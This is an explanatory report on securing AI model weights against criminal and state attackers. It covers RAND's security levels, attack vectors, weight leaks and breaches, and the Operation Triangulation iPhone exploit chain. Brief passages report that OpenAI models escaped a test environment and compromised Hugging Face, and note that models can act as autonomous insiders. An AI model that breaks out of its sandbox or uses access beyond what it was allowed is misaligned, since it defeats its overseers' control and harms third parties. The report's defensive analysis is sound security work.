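# Protecting AI model weights from state-level attackers: what a defence programme can and cannot guarantee

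## What is being defended, from whom, and what a guarantee could mean

Model weight security is the part of information security that aims to stop people copying a trained AI model without its developer's permission. The weights are the billions of numbers a model learns during training, and they carry most of what the developer paid for. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study, put the size of the weights of the most capable models of the day ("frontier models") in the range of terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

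### What a thief gains

Training such a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, the computing needed to run a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a million words of output cost under seven dollars. Besides the weights, the thief needs the model's architecture, meaning the plan for how the numbers fit together, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief also needs servers, which a state could easily buy or rent.

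The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch the requests, refuse some and ban accounts. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" for models that people can download and run themselves. He was talking about models that developers release on purpose, but the same applies to stolen ones.

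The developer also cannot undo the loss. A company can disable a stolen password by issuing a new one, but it has no comparable way to disable stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, explains that hosting sites can take down a copy of a published model, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can keep using it or post it elsewhere. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, there is no public copy to take down.

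Bengio and colleagues expect everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states to be interested in model weights. The attackers who matter most here are advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled and well-funded groups, usually backed by a state, that pursue a chosen target for months or years. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, and ranks protection against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field. Companies must also defend against these groups without the classified intelligence that governments have about who is attacking and how. RAND sorts attackers into five classes and matches a level of protection to each.

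### Where the weights sit

A developer could in principle put the weights on a machine with no connection to any network, an arrangement called an air gap. In practice they have to be in at least five places:

- In training, the weights are spread across the chips of a large cluster, which also writes a copy to storage at intervals so that a crash does not destroy the run.
- Researchers load copies to test them, take them apart and retrain them.
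- The developer's own staff use the models for their daily work, sometimes before the public can.
- Customers reach the model through a public API (application programming interface), the channel by which their software sends requests. The servers that answer need the weights in memory.
- Partners, such as cloud companies, may hold a copy on their own premises, behind defences that the developer does not run.

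A commercial model served through an API cannot be air-gapped, because customers expect an answer at any hour and the machines that hold the weights must accept traffic from the internet. RAND sees some room for the defender, because most uses of a model do not require the ability to read the weights freely. A server can answer questions without offering anyone a command that copies the file. This helps less in research, where people need to inspect and modify the model.

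### How an intrusion proceeds

An outsider must complete four steps to steal the weights. The first is entry, through a stolen password, a deceived employee, a supplier whose software the victim trusts, or a zero-day (a flaw the maker does not yet know about). The machine where the intruder lands rarely holds anything of value, so the second step is to move from machine to machine inside the network, mostly by collecting the passwords and keys that open them. The third is to gain access to an account or machine that can read the weights. The fourth is exfiltration, or moving the data out. The defender can watch for a transfer as large as the weights file, although *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) examines how a thief could shrink the file first.

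An attack on Cursor, which makes a programming tool, showed in October 2026 how far intruders can get with a single stolen key. Cursor had given the key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key opened a store of records from users' coding sessions, some of which contained passwords and keys that let the intruders into several of Cursor's online services. They then used another stolen credential to plant a doctored version of a popular add-on in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor says its production systems and its customers' code repositories were unaffected, so some of its internal defences evidently held.

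Perimeter defence relies on keeping attackers outside a network boundary. It has no inner barriers and trusts whatever is inside, so an intruder with valid credentials looks like a legitimate user. Something similar happened to Uber in the same incident. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts.

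The alternative is defence in depth, which uses several layers so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in. With a perimeter alone, the chance of theft is also 20%, because nothing stops the attacker afterwards. If a defence at each of the three later steps stops half of the intruders who reach it, the chance of theft falls to 2.5%. This works only if the defences fail independently. If one administrator's account can switch off all three, the chance of theft returns to nearly 20% for an attacker who captures that account.

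### What a guarantee has to state

A claim that model weights are "secure" can be checked only if it names the asset, the class of attacker, the period and the probability. For example, a developer might guarantee that a criminal group has less than a 2% chance of copying a model's full weights within two years of its release. Published commitments fall well short of this. Bengio and colleagues find that some developers promise to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others make no public promise. They also find that the companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds. Even the better promises therefore name the asset and the attacker but not the period or the probability.

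The period a guarantee covers gets too little attention. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persists, a stolen weight file will lose much of its value to a competitor within a year or two, so the guarantee for that file need not be permanent. But by then the developer will have a better model on the same clusters, managed by the same people, so the company will still be exposed.

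Over such periods small risks add up. If the chance of theft in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1-p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1-p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1-(1-p)^n

A yearly risk of 5% compounds to about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. To keep the five-year risk to 5%, a developer has to cut the yearly risk to about 1%.

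The n can also count developers or attempts. A state that wants a frontier model may not care much whose it is, and if five developers each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is again 23%. An APT is patient enough to keep trying, and an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

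The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. The formula also assumes that p is constant and that the years (or developers, or attempts) are independent, and neither assumption will hold exactly. A flaw in software that all five developers use could expose them together. If a defence is equally likely to carry no risk or a 10% yearly risk, the average is still 5%, but the five-year risk is just over 20% instead of about 23%. These corrections can be large in particular cases, but we still can't assume that a tolerable yearly risk stays tolerable over a decade.

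### The public record

Two well-known models have leaked. Early in 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The Meta and Mistral files both got out through people who had received them legitimately, without a break-in at the developer.

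As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented case of intruders stealing model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. A year later, that finding needs a qualification because of Fireworks.

Fireworks AI suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the breach that the company discovered on 6 October. On 24 October intruders got in again through a cloud provider that hosted the firm's research machines, and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the company's statement of 9 November lists model weights among the compromised data. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks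 AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists model weights among the affected data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, mentions partially built models but places them in the earlier breach.

None of these accounts identifies the models. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the sensitive files were probably versions that customers had adapted. It seems that intruders have now reached model weights at an AI company and that the company has acknowledged it. As of December 2026, no published account confirms the theft of a frontier developer's closed model.

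The year's most prominent break-in at an AI company does not change this. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models.

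The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. The LLaMA leak became public because someone posted the model, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason not to post it. A victim that does notice may keep quiet. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of it from the press the following year.

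When AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out that no rule in force required public disclosure of such incidents, although California has one for data breaches. It added that other developers' silence did not show that nothing had happened to them. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers about the Fireworks affair because their personal data were involved, but a file of weights has no such list of people to notify. At the end of September Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in writing for data on every known attempt to access their weights, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

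Even if every theft were detected and disclosed, the record so far would be too short to settle much. Suppose five developers went three years without a theft, or fifteen company-years in all. If each company's yearly risk were 5%, there would be a 46% chance of a record that clean. At a yearly risk of 18%, the chance would still be about one in twenty.

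## RAND's five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

Few thefts of model weights are known, so estimates of how safe a set of weights is must rest on the judgement of people who attack and defend networks professionally. RAND collected that judgement in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number.

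### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, two were specialists in insider threats, and four were AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI companies. The other 14 worked at such companies at the time, eight of them in security. Nearly half the interviewees therefore worked for companies that would have to pay for whatever RAND recommended, but they also knew those companies' systems best.

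RAND first listed attack vectors, its term for ways to reach and copy the weights. It included a vector if it found a documented case of success, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several of them said it had worked in operations that never became public.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could debate them in person. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions. They are not true averages, because some experts gave only comments or ranges and most addressed fewer than half of the vectors.

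The scores for recruiting people illustrate the scale. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes (OC1 and OC2), 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting a trained agent hired by the developer scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5.

These probabilities describe a single operation against an average technology company that has only the basic protections of SL1. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the intruder closer to the weights, with several steps still to go. The probabilities are therefore not the chances of losing the weights.

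RAND used the same scores to decide which measures belong at which level. It adds a defence against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it, so it treats a vector with a 15% chance of success as infeasible. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. If a criminal group had an independent 10% chance of making progress through each of these eight, trying them all would give it a 57% chance of making progress through at least one. The real chances may be much smaller, but applying the cut-off to each vector separately doesn't rule out a combined chance this high.

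### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND groups the vectors into nine categories and supplies hundreds of real cases, most of them from outside AI.

| Category | Vectors | A case from RAND's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The fix had been available for over two years. |
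| Compromising credentials | 4 | In 2015 attackers sent tailored deceptive emails to a Ukrainian power distributor, harvested logins and gained control of part of the grid. |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
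| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | In December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, and extracted data from infected systems. |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | The security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. It suspected state actors behind all of them. |
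| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attackers reached the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because of her views on US policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. |

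The data Microsoft exposed was 19 times the size of a two-terabyte model, and attackers could have reached it without breaking in. Other attack methods cost very little. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer sells for $180, and an attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to enter a building.

According to RAND, recruiting an employee is also easier than most people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who is asking and why. The recruiter may tell someone who thinks AI is moving too fast that the copied file will help slow it down, and give a different reason to someone who wants more openness.

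RAND concludes that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Even if a developer's software has no flaws, a cleaner could steal the weights, or an attacker could copy them from a forgotten backup.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND defines the classes by what an operation can draw on. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations |
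|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
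| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run operations in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. To know which level it needs, a developer has to guess which state might want its weights and how badly.

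Stealing GPT-4 through an OC4 operation at $10 million would have cost about an eighth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training it. States rarely spend the full amount because they already have tools and access from earlier operations. RAND warns that estimates of what an attack costs from scratch therefore overstate what it costs them. An OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would have cost far more than training GPT-4, so a state would need a reason other than saving money, such as being unable to build the model itself.

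OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, who have fewer resources than a gang but already have access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that has protected itself against gangs but not against its own staff is therefore not at SL3.

RAND also assumes that the attacking state is foreign. It expects the weights to be significantly harder to protect if the developer's own government uses its intelligence services at home.

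All five of RAND's attacker classes consist of people. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues that developers must also treat their own models as a new type of insider, one that may act with more autonomy than security teams have ever had to deal with. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no staff or budget in RAND's sense, so it isn't obvious where they belong on the scale.

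### What each level adds

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, then lists the measures it considers the minimum for stopping them. Each list includes everything from the levels below. RAND calls the lists benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still be breached by a criminal group.

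At SL1, most of the protection comes from ordinary modern products. The company stores the encrypted weights mainly with a standard cloud provider and logs which accounts open them. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the company normally installs software updates within two weeks. RAND considers this insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers".

SL2 consists largely of applying basic security measures everywhere. Weights may no longer be stored on laptops. Anyone who accesses them must log in with a physical security key, which resists the phishing emails that defeat weaker second factors. The company searches its own network for stray copies, an outside firm tests the defences, and someone qualified is on call at all hours. SL2 is still not designed to stop malicious employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

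SL3 brings in the insiders, and this changes daily work much more. Even authorised staff should no longer be able to simply read the weights. RAND suggests three ways of working with them instead:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for copying.
- Staff run whatever code they like, but a tight cap limits how much data can come out.
- Staff work freely in a room with no network connection, and no electronic device may enter or leave.

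Many existing research tools fail this test because they give full access. RAND also caps the number of people at 100 for the second arrangement, 50 for the sealed room and 20 for making copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Outside testers receive employee credentials so they can act as insiders. The security team must have at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. RAND would keep third-party services away from the weights, a rule that is hard to reconcile with the practice of placing copies with partners.

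From SL4 on, the attackers are states, and RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights move to physically separate machines, where hardware limits the flow of outgoing data. Confidential computing, which runs a program inside a hardware-protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, protects the weights while the chips use them. Changes to the code that handles the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to notice malicious ones. The company vets its investors and expands its security team to about 100 people, at least ten of whom should have first-hand experience with state-level operations. The team can veto product decisions.

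SL5 requires the developer to take the weights off the network entirely, except where the model serves users. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form. Nobody may work on the system alone. RAND allows no recovery mechanism, so if a key is lost, the data is lost too. The developer must write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Senior staff must have physical protection.

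A model that serves customers cannot be isolated this way. For such models, RAND proposes a sealed device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for exporting the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

### How the promises weaken

RAND words its definitions more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most standard operations" by leading institutions. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest institutions.

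Saying that a defence will likely succeed is a forecast, while saying that this claim is plausible means only that a reasonable person could make it. The word "most", which is missing at SL3, also allows for many failures. A defence that stops 90% of operations meets that standard, yet it would have a 65% chance of failing at least once against ten independent attempts. A leading state that runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year could direct ten of them at one developer without much difficulty.

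### Two, four and eight independent layers

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even when an attacker has defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed, even though the remaining layers would still protect the weights.

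The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days. An attacker with two zero-days can break two layers but not a third. RAND points out that software monitoring and a few extra layers are not much help against an attacker with 50. It gives no calculation behind the figures of two, four and eight, so they are best read as how much redundancy the experts wanted.

Suppose each layer fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, eight layers all fail together with a probability of

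0.3^8 ≈ 0.00007

or about 0.007%, which is one operation in 15,000. Now add one shared cause that defeats every layer at once, such as an administrator who manages them all, and give it a probability of 5%. The chance of total failure is then at least 5%, however many layers there are.

| Layers | All fail if independent | All fail with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | about 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
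| 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

If the shared cause remains, going from four layers to eight reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. Keeping four layers and halving the probability of the shared cause to 2.5% would reduce the risk to 3.3%. So after the first few layers, a developer gains more by finding and removing what the layers have in common than by adding more.

RAND's interviewees described one way that several layers of security can fail together. Even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, a few people in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the keys. Some of them know little about technology and are easier to deceive. This explains why SL5 forbids recovering lost keys, because any recovery procedure would be a way around all eight layers.

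The multiplication also applies only if the attacker has to pass through the layers. Eight layers around the main copy do not protect a second copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot about.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including OC5. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Their feasibility scores also varied much more for states than for OC1 to OC3. States are the attackers a frontier developer has most reason to fear, so the framework's judgments are least certain where the threat is greatest.

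RAND's list of past victims counts against the optimists' view. It includes US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The pessimists' claim is harder to test because successful defences against top-priority operations rarely make the news. Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

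Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless this number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. As an illustration, if each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else to, the yearly risk would be 2% with 20 people, nearly 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. This assumes that anyone with access can copy the weights. RAND's restricted interfaces are meant to let more people use the weights without letting more people copy them.

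The experts argued just as heatedly about caps on outgoing data, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing and sound basic infrastructure are valuable. They found it easier to agree on which measures belong on each list than on which contribute most to security, so a developer that can afford only half the SL4 list gets little help in choosing which half.

### Putting a number on SL5

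Some people who use the term SL5 attach a probability to it, though RAND does not. In one online exchange, a participant took it to mean an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A critic with experience in formal security work replied that the only way to achieve this would be not to create the model.

The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. The critic took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three main aims, as important as its own survival, while the other participant meant one of its three most important cyber operations of the year. After reading RAND's definition of OC5, the critic accepted that the attacker was somewhat weaker than they had assumed, but still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file in use.

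The critic made two claims that need different evidence. The first is that RAND's measures would fail even if a company adopted them all, partly because RAND had left out standard espionage techniques. This is hard to assess, since RAND's catalogue does include bribery, extortion, planted employees and eavesdropping. The second is that no company would adopt them all. In the critic's experience, clients who heard what a given level of assurance required would refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent. This claim is easier to check, most obviously by looking at whether companies adopt the isolation and supply-chain rules at SL5.

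RAND's isolation rules are strongest for weights that are not in use. For weights that serve customers, RAND proposed the sealed device, which did not yet exist, so its report gives the critic some support on this point.

Even the favourable reading of SL5 leaves a good deal of risk. An 80 to 90% chance of going two years without a theft means a yearly risk of 5 to 11%. If the attacker kept up the effort for five years, the risk would compound to 23 to 43%.

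### How far developers have got

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It meant that several necessary parts still had to be developed and that AI developers would probably need help from the national security community. RAND had avoided including measures that depended on new research or whose feasibility was unknown. Its assessment reflected the state of engineering at the time and is now more than two years old.

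In May 2025 Thiergart still thought the industry was not on track for SL5. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 by about mid-2028. She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind.

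This is one person's judgement. Thiergart said the information had not been stated publicly, and she named no companies and gave no method. She talks to the developers regularly, which makes her better informed than most outsiders, but she was also arguing for faster investment in security, so she had some reason to stress the gap. If she was right, most frontier developers in mid-2025 did not yet have reliable protection against their own employees, let alone against states.

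For 2026, the public evidence consists mainly of companies' promises. The *International AI Safety Report* noted promises to defend against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which match RAND's definition of SL3. Such promises show the level of security a company is aiming for, but its actual security might be well below that. RAND (2026) has also extended the framework to algorithmic insights, which are the ideas behind a model as opposed to its weights.

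Outsiders can use RAND's remarks on cloud services as a rough check on any claim to have reached SL4. In 2024 RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide the isolation this level requires, though a specially built one might. A developer that claims SL4 but runs its best model on ordinary rented servers would have to explain how it achieved that isolation. It could also publish results from the tests RAND describes, such as how far a well-funded red team got when it started with an employee's credentials.

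## Unknown software flaws: Operation Triangulation and the AI search for vulnerabilities

RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5 because the strongest attackers have many zero-days. A spying campaign against the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security software company, shows how an attacker combines several zero-days and how long the attack can go unnoticed. Kaspersky began publishing its analysis in June 2023 under the name Operation Triangulation.

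### Four flaws in one message

The attack began with a message sent over Apple's iMessage service. Kaspersky (2023) found that the attachment contained an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The phone showed no alert, and the owner did not have to open or tap anything.

A modern phone confines each program, so code that gets into one of them cannot read everything else. The attackers therefore needed a chain of exploits for different flaws. Four of these flaws were zero-days:

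- A flaw in the way the phone handled fonts let the attackers run their first code. 9to5Mac traces the faulty font instruction back to the early 1990s.
- A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, gave them far wider access to the phone.
- An undocumented feature of Apple's chips let them bypass a protection built into the hardware, as Paganini (2023), in *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*, reports.
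- A flaw in the Safari browser let them run more code after they had used the browser to check that they had the right victim. HotHardware's *Kaspersky Exposes Secret iPhone Feature Hackers Used To Spy On Apple Devices* explains that this code used two further exploits to regain full control and then loaded the spyware.

The spyware ran with the highest privileges and could download extra modules. According to The Stack, the data and functions it could access included text messages, contacts, location, microphone and camera. The spyware ran only in memory, and the attackers' code deleted the original message. Restarting the phone removed the spyware, but the attackers could reinfect it by sending another message.

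Three Kaspersky researchers called Operation Triangulation "the most sophisticated attack chain we have ever seen". They attributed it to a previously unidentified APT group. The Stack attributes the attack to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in its headline, but that is the outlet's own attribution, not Kaspersky's.

### How Kaspersky noticed

Early in 2023 Kaspersky's monitoring system detected odd traffic on the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. Analysts could not read the encrypted traffic, but they could see which servers the phones contacted, in what order and for how long. In a recurring sequence, a phone fetched what looked like an attachment from Apple's messaging servers, exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute and then opened a longer session with another one.

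The analysts learned much less from the phones themselves. Kaspersky says the available forensic tools did not work on recent iPhones, so the analysts examined backup copies, in which they found neither the exploit nor the spyware. But when they compared the times of the suspicious connections with the records in the backups, they found that an obsolete system program, which should never have run, had been transferring data at the same moments. They assumed that the attackers were listening through the phones, so they met in person and put the phones in airplane mode or in shielded bags.

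The analysts took several months to recover the whole chain. They had to wait for the attackers to infect colleagues' phones again, and their first plan for intercepting the message failed. They got the attachment by corrupting its download, so that the exploit never ran and could not delete the evidence. Kaspersky's *Dissecting TriangleDB, a Triangulation spyware implant* notes that finding one exploit in a chain often does not lead to the others.

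The four flaws got the attackers past the phones' own defences, but Kaspersky's network monitoring was a separate layer of defence and eventually detected the stolen data leaving. The oldest traces of infection dated from 2019, which suggests that the attackers went unnoticed for more than three years. Kaspersky was also somewhat lucky that data left over its Wi-Fi at all. In one record it published, from September 2022, the obsolete program sent all its data over the mobile phone network, which Wi-Fi monitoring does not cover.

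### What prompt updates could have done

According to 9to5Mac, the entry flaw worked until Apple released iOS 16.2 in December 2022. Until then, even someone who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed, because no fix existed.

Updates probably did help after that date, since iOS 15.7 was the newest version Kaspersky had seen infected when it disclosed the campaign in June 2023. But the spyware could also block updates. Kaspersky saw installation attempts fail with an error message, and it advised owners to fully reset infected phones and then update them immediately. Prompt patching might have ended the campaign some months earlier but could not have prevented it.

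Reducing what a stranger's message can trigger might have worked better. Kaspersky told a reader that Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that switches off many features attackers often exploit, would most probably help against this attack. It works against flaws that nobody has found yet, but makes the phone less convenient to use. RAND's restricted interfaces for model weights follow the same principle, since removing a function also removes any exploitable flaws in it.

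### The stock of unknown flaws

An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, including people and companies in the agency's own country. Alternatively, it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The Stack notes that intelligence services everywhere hold on to carefully chosen flaws in widely used software, and that Britain's GCHQ has explained publicly when it does so. US officials weigh the choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

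Whether a government should keep a flaw secret depends largely on how likely someone else is to find it. If a rival will probably find it next month, keeping it secret gains little and leaves the country exposed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, an honest review would rarely end in a vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stock.

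For the 2017 RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart obtained more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group and traced what had happened to the underlying flaws. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than 1.51 years and another quarter for more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Turning a flaw into a working exploit took 22 days on average.

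Ablon and Bogart found no pattern to which flaws lasted longest. According to The Intercept (2017), makers fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones, and flaws in widely available programs did not disappear any sooner. A state therefore cannot easily predict which flaws in its stock will last, so it has reason to hold more than it needs.

They also estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a given stock within a year. Ablon warned in the Black Hat conference slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that this figure changes a lot with the time interval chosen. Logan Brown, who ran a company that sold zero-days, had seen much shorter lifetimes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he said that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. Both the study and Brown's estimate date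 from 2017, before AI models could search for flaws.

The size of any state's stock of zero-days is secret, and public counts cover only those detected in use. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 for 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They count a flaw in the year it is disclosed, so the Triangulation flaws could appear in 2023 at the earliest, even if the attackers had been using them for years.

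Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to particular kinds of attacker. It linked 18 of these to companies that sell spyware to governments, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals. This was the first year in which spyware companies accounted for more zero-days than traditional state espionage groups, so a state that cannot find flaws itself can evidently buy them.

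Nearly half of the 90 flaws were in business software and equipment, and 21 were in security and networking products. State espionage groups often break in through the devices that sit between a company's internal network and the internet. Many of these devices cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

### How long a four-flaw chain lasts

Suppose a chain needs four flaws, and each has a 5.7% chance of being found and fixed within a year. If the four are independent, the chance that the chain still works after a year is

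(1-0.057)^4 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. If AI raised the yearly chance for each flaw to 50%, only about 6% of such chains would survive the year.

The 5.7% is probably too low for this purpose, because it covers only discovery by outsiders. A software maker can also remove a flaw by accident when it rewrites the code around it. If flaws disappear at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% disappear each year, and 56% of four-flaw chains survive a year. If flaws last one year on average, as Brown estimates, 63% would disappear each year.

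The sum also leaves out replacement, which matters more. An attacker that loses one flaw can use another that does the same job. The table shows how the results change if the attacker starts the year with two or five interchangeable flaws for each of the four links.

| Yearly chance of losing a flaw | Chain survives with one flaw per link | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 79% | 99% | nearly 100% |
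| 13.5% | 56% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 32% | 88% |
| 63% | 2% | 13% | 65% |

Even at a 50% yearly loss, an attacker with twenty flaws would usually still have a working chain at the end of the year, while an attacker with exactly four would almost certainly not. Faster discovery therefore hurts attackers with small stocks first. The table also assumes that the attacker finds no new flaws during the year. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese operators stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code, which they could use to find further flaws in those companies' products.

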